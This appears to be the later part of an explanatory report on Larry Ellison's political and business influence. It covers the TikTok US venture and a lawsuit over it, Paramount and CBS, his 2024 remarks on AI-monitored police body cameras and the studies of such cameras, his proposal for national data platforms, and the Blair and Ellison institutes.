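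One plaintiff, a former ByteDance employee using a pseudonym, alleges that ByteDance staff, including some in China, help write searches of American user data and often receive the results. The venture's general counsel told the White House in March 2026 that outside ByteDance staff may not directly access or retrieve the data. Both accounts could be true, because someone can receive summary figures without direct access to the database. Ballou also points out that the Apple and Google app stores list a ByteDance subsidiary as the American app's publisher, which is easier to check than the employee's account.

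### Outages, censorship complaints and official responses

Within days of the deal's closing, over the weekend of 24 January 2026, a winter storm cut power to an Oracle data centre, and TikTok malfunctioned. Users complained that the new owners were suppressing videos about immigration raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said his office had confirmed cases in which criticism of Trump was suppressed, but gave no details, according to The Star's *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026). He announced a review and asked the state's justice department to decide whether TikTok had broken the law.

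TikTok denied any censorship and blamed the power failure. Oracle's spokesman, Michael Egbert, gave Reuters the same explanation (Singh). Michigan Public (2026) reported that researchers later found the outage had disrupted posts of every kind, not only political ones. That is good evidence against the censorship theory for those few days, since targeted suppression should have hit political videos harder. It can't show how the venture will moderate content in future.

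The outage did expose a practical weakness in TikTok's reliance on Oracle's data centres. TechRadar's *Another Oracle data center issue was apparently to blame* reported that an Oracle fault had apparently taken TikTok down again in early March. Ballou argues that Trump chose the buyers for their connections, not their competence. Two outages in six weeks lend that some support, but Oracle had hosted TikTok for years before becoming an owner.

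The federal government has treated the security problem as solved. A 2022 law bans TikTok from government devices and covers apps from ByteDance or "an entity owned by" ByteDance. In *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), dated 16 July, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that "owned" means holding a controlling stake, so a 19.9% share doesn't count. The budget director, Russell Vought, lifted the ban on 10 August in *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026).

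The lawyers' reading of "owned" is defensible, because few people would say a minority shareholder owns a company. Their factual findings are weaker. They relied on the letter from the venture's own general counsel and conceded that different facts could call their interpretation into question. They also described the venture as "wholly controlled by American interests", although one of its three managing investors is from Abu Dhabi. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) criticizes the opinion on different grounds. The site had always thought the fears about TikTok were overblown, and finds it suspicious that they vanished once Trump's friends had a stake.

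The court may never decide these questions in Ballou's lawsuit. The government argues that his clients filed too late and that owning shares in TikTok's competitors doesn't give two of them the right to sue. In July 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington left that dispute to the judges who will hear the whole case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

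### Paramount, CBS and Warner Bros. Discovery

The Ellison family also needed federal approval for its media deals. In July 2025 Paramount, which owns CBS and was then under its previous owners, paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump over a CBS interview with Kamala Harris. Later that month the Federal Communications Commission approved the takeover of Paramount by David Ellison's company, Skydance. Skydance had promised the commission a range of viewpoints in its news and an ombudsman to handle complaints of bias.

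Ballou alleges that Larry Ellison assured Trump he would make CBS News more conservative, and that he discussed firing CNN anchors whom Trump dislikes. Ellison guaranteed his son's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN. The claim about the anchors rests on a November 2025 *Guardian* report that cited unnamed sources.

Trump hasn't always treated the family as allies. In December 2025 he complained that CBS's *60 Minutes* had become worse under its new owners. When Ballou filed in April 2026, the Warner Bros. purchase still needed the administration's approval. An owner awaiting such approval has reason to please the president, even without an explicit bargain.

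### Ellison's influence on AI policy

The TikTok deal is the clearest example of a federal decision that benefited Ellison and that Trump linked to him. But Oracle had already worked for TikTok, which gave the government a reason to choose it other than Ellison's influence. The evidence that he influenced AI policy is weaker and consists mostly of his access to Trump and decisions that suited Oracle.

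Chip exports are the best example. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Glueck, the Oracle executive who now sits on TikTok's board, had publicly called the plan one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule. Oracle got what it wanted, but Nvidia had also campaigned against the rule, and Trump's officials had their own reasons to drop a Biden policy.

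Oracle's lobbying filings can't settle the matter. Companies must disclose each quarter what they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise, but not what they ask for or what officials reply. Ellison's own conversations with Trump may not appear in the filings.

Oracle's federal contracts show little sign of special treatment. In December 2022, under Biden, the Pentagon chose Oracle, Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced a deal that gave agencies a 75% discount on some Oracle software. It made similar agreements with Oracle's competitors.

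Trump also ordered agencies in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for large data centres. The order helps Oracle, which needs sites for OpenAI, but it also helps every other large cloud company. It doesn't bind state officials, such as the land commissioner who rejected part of Oracle's plans in New Mexico.

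## Ellison on AI surveillance and government data, and the institutes he funds

Oracle's role in TikTok revived interest in Ellison's comments to investors a year earlier about AI and cameras. He had predicted that "citizens will be on their best behavior" because cameras would constantly record them. In September 2025 Ma wrote that the comments had gained "fresh relevance". Oracle didn't respond to Ma's request for comment.

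### The remarks of September 2024

Ellison was answering questions at Oracle's meeting for financial analysts on 12 September 2024. Oracle (2024) lists the session at about 74 minutes. *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* (Koebler, 2024) transcribes the relevant passages for the technology site 404 Media, which also posted a clip of nearly five minutes.

Ellison started with schools, where AI cameras would recognize anyone who didn't belong on campus and immediately alert someone. He then turned to the police. He said Oracle's body camera, two lenses on a vest connected to the officer's smartphone, cost $70, compared with perhaps $7,000 for a normal one. The comparison is misleading because $70 can't cover the phone, data connection, storage and software, which police departments usually buy together. Bend Source reports that an Oregon sheriff's office agreed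 in June 2026 to pay the market leader, Axon, $2.4 million over five years for 205 cameras and 90 tasers, or about $8,100 per device.

The Oracle camera would keep recording even when an officer asked for two minutes of privacy in the bathroom or an hour for lunch with friends. "The truth is, we don't really turn it off," Ellison said. Oracle would seal those parts of the recording until a judge ordered their release. The rest of the video would go to headquarters, where AI would monitor it constantly. Ellison didn't say whether the AI would also monitor the sealed parts.

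Ellison's example was the killing of Tyre Nichols, whom five Memphis police officers beat in January 2023. He said this couldn't happen under his system, because AI would recognize the assault, sound an alarm and notify the chief. He said both police and citizens would therefore be "on their best behavior", and added that "the cars have cameras on them". Finally, he said drones would follow fleeing cars in place of high-speed chases and look for people near forest fires.

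Some coverage left out this order. Hetzner (2024), in *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*, led with the line about citizens and compared Ellison's idea to China's social credit system. The comparison goes too far, since Ellison proposed no scores, blacklists or penalties. The right-wing outlet Blaze Media also criticized the system in *Tech titan Larry Ellison teases AI-powered surveillance state*, calling it a high-tech panopticon, after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

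Ellison was mostly talking about police accountability. Nearly all the detail concerns officers, and the alarm is meant to stop them from hurting people. But he also welcomed mass surveillance as part of the same product. School cameras and drones watch the public, and he presented the public's good behaviour as a benefit of constant recording. He offered privacy to officers, who could ask for a break, but not to the people they met on the street.

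The Memphis example is weaker than he made it sound. Officers at the scene were wearing body cameras, and a police camera on a pole filmed the beating, but being recorded didn't stop the officers. His argument therefore depends entirely on the live alarm.

### Whether watching improves conduct

The best test of ordinary body cameras comes from Washington, D.C. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock worked with the city's police to randomly assign 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. The police introduced the cameras district by district between June 2015 and May 2016, and the researchers tracked each district for at least seven months. Most officers followed their assignments. Officers assigned cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for those assigned to go without.

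The cameras made no detectable difference. These are the estimated effects among the 1,922 officers in the seven regular districts:

| Outcome, per 1,000 officers per year | Estimated effect of cameras | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of force | +74 | 87 |
| Civilian complaints | +57 | 41 |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | −128 | 277 |

The 95% confidence interval for uses of force runs from about 97 fewer to 245 more, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. Officers without cameras worked beside colleagues who had them on about a third of calls, and may also have behaved better as a result. But Yokum and colleagues found no change in either group after the cameras arrived, which makes this less likely. They also found no effect at night, when fewer bystanders are filming.

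Other research has found broadly similar results. *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, a 2020 review of 30 evaluations, found no consistent effect on the use of force, although complaints tended to fall.

Ellison could reply that these studies tested recording without supervision. Departments review only a small fraction of their footage, so officers have little reason to expect anyone to see a given video. Software can now review all of it, and researchers have begun to test whether that makes a difference.

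*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports randomized trials of AI review in two large American police agencies. AI review significantly reduced substandard professionalism in the agency under a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement to reform, and made highly professional encounters more common in the agency without outside oversight. The paper describes the results as "mixed but positive".

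The first department was probably Aurora, Colorado, which was under such a decree. According to a *Denver Post* report carried by the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, profanity, insults, threats and similar language fell by 57% among 220 Aurora officers over six months of AI review. The city let its $250,000 contract with the software's maker, Truleo, expire before the results came out.

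Two small Arizona departments also tried Truleo for six months each, with 35 officers in Apache Junction and 55 in Casa Grande. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports that officers under AI review earned more high ratings for professionalism, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. The combined result for both departments was sensitive to corrections for testing many outcomes at once, and with so few officers, a handful of incidents could change it.

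These trials modestly support Ellison's view that supervision works better than recording alone. But the strongest results concern how officers speak, and Truleo's own software produced the professionalism ratings in Arizona. Officers can learn which phrases earn a good rating without becoming less violent. All of the trials tested review after the event. None tested an alarm that interrupts a beating, or whether constant recording improves the public's behaviour.

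AI review can also help outsiders check a police force. In *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* (2026), Voigt, Camp and colleagues applied AI to body-camera footage from New York, where a federal court had found in 2013 that stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional. The analysis found that officers had underreported stops, and it found racial disparities in how they treated people, according to the University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* (2026). In Ellison's design, only the chief receives the alerts, so he or she could ignore such findings.

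### Privacy and the law

In Police1's *AI in policing*, Philip Lukens, a former police chief in Alliance, Nebraska, agreed with part of Ellison's plan. He thinks AI should take over paperwork, organize data and help review video so that officers can spend more time with the public. He also agreed that drones can reach a scene before a patrol car, although officers still have to follow.

Lukens objected to the camera that keeps recording after it appears to be switched off. Many departments let members of the public ask an officer to stop recording, and secretly continuing would betray their trust. Officers would lose their privacy too, possibly without their unions knowing. He also warned that constant monitoring can frighten people out of lawful behaviour, and that AI trained on records from over-policed neighbourhoods will send police back to those neighbourhoods.

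Lukens cited a ruling on aerial surveillance that had been overturned. Baltimore had flown planes that photographed most of the city for up to 12 hours a day. A panel of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the programme in 2020, finding little invasion of privacy. The full court reversed it by eight votes to seven in June 2021, three years before Lukens wrote. It held that using the images to reconstruct people's movements over days was a search, and that police violated the Fourth Amendment by doing so without a warrant.

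The later decision binds only five states, but it matters for Ellison's plan. A drone that follows one fleeing car for ten minutes is probably lawful, but a network of cameras on officers, cars and drones that lets police trace anyone's past week looks much more like Baltimore's planes. The same issue has come up in Seattle, where an independent audit recommended that police get a warrant before using their Real Time Crime Center to track people, according to *Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools* (2026).

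### What Oracle and other companies sell

Oracle sells body-worn police cameras as part of a police suite it launched in November 2022, nearly two years before Ellison's remarks. By October 2023, departments in California, Colorado, Minnesota and Texas had chosen the suite, Oracle said, though not necessarily with cameras.

The sheriff's office in Wright County, Minnesota, is the clearest example of a customer using the cameras. In October 2025, 70% of its 176 sworn staff were wearing them, according to Oracle (2025). Live streaming to the command centre was planned but had not started.

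The product partly matches Ellison's description. It records in the background even when an officer forgets to press the button. An Oracle manager told Police1 that up to five days of video could be recovered through a secure portal. The manager didn't mention a court order. Oracle has also promoted a platform that combines drone feeds, body cameras and security cameras, partly for school safety, according to IoT Practitioner's *How real-time communications improve public safety outcomes and police transparency*.

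None of the new features that Oracle (2025) announced for the suite detects police misconduct and alerts a chief. They include voice commands, licence-plate checks, dictated reports and warnings about dangerous suspects. Ellison had told analysts, in the present tense, that "we're using AI to monitor the video", but a year later Oracle was advertising a connected camera with an AI assistant.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, estimates that a general AI model such as Google's Gemini can analyse video for roughly 10 cents an hour. At that price, reviewing 2,000 hours of video a year for each of Wright County's 176 officers would cost about $35,000.

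Public resistance may be a bigger obstacle. Sahan Journal reports that Flock, which sells licence-plate cameras, faced a backlash that included vandalism across Minnesota and the country in 2026. The sheriff of Anoka County signed a Flock contract just small enough not to need the county board's approval, and some residents accused him of evading oversight. The Oregon sheriff who bought Axon's cameras left out plate readers because people feared that federal immigration authorities would get the data. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a 2025 civil-liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends that elected bodies authorize such tools and that independent researchers test their claimed benefits.

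### One database for a whole country

In February 2025, Ellison described a larger plan for government data in a conversation with former British prime minister Tony Blair at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. The newsletter thewinepress quotes him as saying that countries should move all their data into "a single, if you will, unified data platform", which an AI model could then use to answer any question. He called this step the "missing link" and named the United Arab Emirates and Britain's National Health Service as rich sources of population data.

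Ellison wanted to include health records, genetic data, economic data and maps of land use. In return he promised better and cheaper medical care, higher crop yields and less fraud against government programmes. Some of this is plausible. A doctor treats a patient better with the full medical history, and an agency can catch a false claim by comparing it with tax records. But these uses only require linking particular records, not putting all of a country's data in one place.

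OpenSAFELY, a system built at Oxford during the Covid pandemic, is an alternative. Researchers send their code to the computers that hold NHS patient records and get back only summary results, so the records never move. This works well for research on whole populations but is less useful for treating an individual patient, whose doctor has to see the actual record.

Hackers could do more damage by breaking into a single database, and officials could more easily use the data for purposes people never agreed to. Genetic data is especially sensitive because it reveals information about relatives and nobody can change it after a leak. In early 2025, around the time of the Dubai conversation, hackers stole patient data from old servers at Cerner, the health-records company Oracle had bought in 2022 for about $28 billion. Blaze Media notes that in July 2024 Oracle had agreed to pay $115 million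 to settle a lawsuit that accused it of building and selling "digital dossiers" on hundreds of millions of people.

Oracle would also profit from the plan, since it sells databases and health-records software. Critics also point to the company's origins. Naked Capitalism's *Larry Ellison’s Dark Vision for OUR Future* (2025) quotes a Gizmodo article on how Oracle took its name from a CIA project and had the agency as its first customer. That history shows how long Oracle has sold to governments, but the recent breach and settlement are better reasons for caution.

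### The Tony Blair Institute

Blair was interviewing a donor to his own institute. Ellison's foundation gave the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, which advises governments, $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and pledged another $218 million, according to a September 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the *New Statesman*. Former staff told the reporters that the institute had promoted Oracle's interests. The institute says it is independent of its donors.

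The Tony Blair Institute's advice often resembles Ellison's. In 2024 it proposed an NHS-controlled trust to give researchers access to health data, and in February 2025 it published a plan for a National Data Library to link government records. That April, the British government announced a £600 million health-data research service with the Wellcome Trust.

This is weak evidence that Ellison's money changed British policy. Labour had promised a National Data Library in its 2024 manifesto, and an independent review by the scientist Cathie Sudlow had also recommended a national health-data service. Blair favoured large government databases long before Ellison funded him, and his government passed a law for national identity cards in 2006. The money has mainly let the institute hire many more people to argue for what Blair already believed.

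The evidence from Africa is more direct. In 2021 Oracle and the institute announced that Ghana, Rwanda and Sierra Leone would manage vaccination records on Oracle's cloud. The institute, which advises governments, had helped bring them a product from its largest donor's company. The countries may well have benefited, but they would have had good reason to seek advice from someone without that connection.

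### The Ellison Institute of Technology

Ellison has been more involved in directing the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT), a research organisation in Oxford. It grew out of a medical institute in Los Angeles that he founded in 2016 with a $200 million gift to the University of Southern California. EIT now works on health, food, clean energy and the use of AI in government.

EIT is a for-profit company that can own inventions, start businesses and invest in other companies. In 2025, it led a $60 million investment in Wild Bioscience, an Oxford spin-out that develops improved crops. In a speech that October, Ellison described similar work, including robotic greenhouses and wheat modified to absorb more carbon dioxide, according to *Oracle at AI World 2025*.

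Oxford University announced an alliance with EIT in December 2024, with an initial £130 million for joint research and scholarships. In September 2025 EIT committed £118 million to a vaccine programme led by the Oxford Vaccine Group. Researchers plan to expose volunteers to bacteria under controlled conditions, record how their immune systems respond, and use AI to find which responses protect people. That could help scientists design vaccines against infections such as pneumonia, where existing vaccines miss many strains, or *Staphylococcus aureus*, which has no vaccine.

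Even if the two commitments don't overlap, they total about $330 million, roughly 0.25% of Ellison's fortune in November 2026. The campus will cost far more. EIT planned to open its first buildings in 2027 and eventually to employ as many as 7,000 people in Oxford.

John Bell, an Oxford medical professor, took charge of EIT in 2024. In August 2025 Ellison appointed Santa Ono, a former president of the University of Michigan, as global president, and within weeks Bell announced that he was leaving. EIT was expanding at the time, and it lost its best local connection in Bell, who had advised British governments on health research for years and knew Oxford well.

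EIT is also central to Ellison's plans for his fortune. In 2010 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public but non-binding promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, and said he would give at least 95%. In 2025 he said he was amending the pledge to concentrate his resources on EIT. He controls EIT and could profit from it, so the money he puts into it isn't a gift in the usual sense. The research may still be as useful as anything a charity would fund, but Ellison can change or end it as he likes, and its budget depends on a fortune that is mostly Oracle stock.

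There is little sign so far that EIT has affected government policy. Its influence has been on Oxford, where it pays for research the university would struggle to fund itself.
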